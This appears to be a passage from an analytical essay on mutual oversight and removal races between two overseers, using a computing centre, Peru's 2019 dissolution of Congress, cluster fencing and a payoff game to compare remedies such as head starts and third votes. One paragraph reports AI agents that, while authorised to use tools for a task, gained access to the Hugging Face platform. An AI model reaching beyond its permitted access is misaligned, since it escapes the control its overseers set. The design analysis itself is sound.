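At the computing centre, B's old administrator password was an illegitimate ability of this kind. It would be more dangerous after B's removal, because B could use it to lock A out of the system. If the password stops working before the removal takes effect, B has authority that it can't use for a while. This usually does less harm, unless B is the only overseer watching the cooling unit that night. The best approach is a single step that ends authority and access together, as in the repaired example.

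The model can't be used to determine who was president of Peru on the night of 30 September 2019, because it applies only to policies whose conflicts have already been resolved. On Congress's account, Aráoz had the authority of the president, but only Vizcarra had the ability to act as one. On the court's account, Vizcarra had both. A judgment for Congress would have changed the list of who had authority, but somebody would still have had to persuade the police to obey a different president.

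Clusters use separate tools to remove a machine's authority and its ability to act. A machine without quorum has lost its authority, but it stops only if its own software is working properly. Fencing removes its ability to act even if that software has failed. AI agents raise the same issue. Marino and colleagues mention the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, while authorised to use tools for a task, gained access to the Hugging Face platform. Withdrawing such an agent's authorisation does little unless it also loses its access.

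The test for legitimacy is too strict for a whole charter because it counts every action without a matching power as a fault, even if the action is harmless. An author can limit the test to actions that would start, stop or remove something.

### How well the remedies preserve mutual oversight

The remedies differ in whether they make it less tempting to strike first and in who can check whom after a removal.

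| Remedy | Does striking first still pay? | Oversight after a removal |
|---|---|---|
| First valid removal counts | Yes | The winner has no check until someone replaces the loser |
| Random delay | Yes | The same, with the winner chosen by luck |
| Fixed head start | Only for the favoured overseer | The favoured overseer has no check |
| Both leave office | No, if neither can remove the other alone | Their successors check each other |
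| Wait for contact after a restart | Yes | Resumes once both are back |
| Third vote before removal | Only with the third party's support | The third party can check the winner |

A random delay protects the service but gives the overseers no less reason to fear each other. If both act, each now has an even chance of getting 2 or 0, which averages 1, the same as before. So waiting is still an overseer's best choice only if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to wait.

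A fixed head start can prevent the race. Suppose that A wins every race, so that if both attack, A gets 2 and B gets 0. B can't gain by attacking, because if A attacks, B gets 0 anyway, and if A waits, B does better to wait too. A can therefore expect B to wait, and A also prefers waiting, since it gets 3 that way and only 2 by attacking. This holds only while A would rather keep B than be alone. If A's payoff for removing B rises above 3, B can't prevent its removal. B can oversee A only as long as A wants it to, which is the usual weakness of a rule that ranks one overseer above the other.

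The third vote works better, as long as it comes before the removal takes effect. A then gains nothing by acting first, and B has less reason to remove A out of fear. The extra computer in a cluster votes within seconds, while Peru's court voted after more than three months. The extra computer has little power on its own. If it fails, the other two still have two of the three votes and carry on, so its vote matters only when they are out of contact. A charter could similarly let A and B replace C by agreement, though C might still always side with the same overseer.

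Any of these remedies can include a time limit. If every removal lasted only a tenth as long, all the gains and losses in the game would shrink in proportion, so the threshold for waiting would stay at one half. But an overseer that removed another out of fear would do much less damage, and would soon have to explain itself to the one it had removed. Peru's constitution has such a limit. Under Article 136, if the president dissolves Congress and the election doesn't take place within four months, the old Congress returns with all its powers and dismisses the cabinet.
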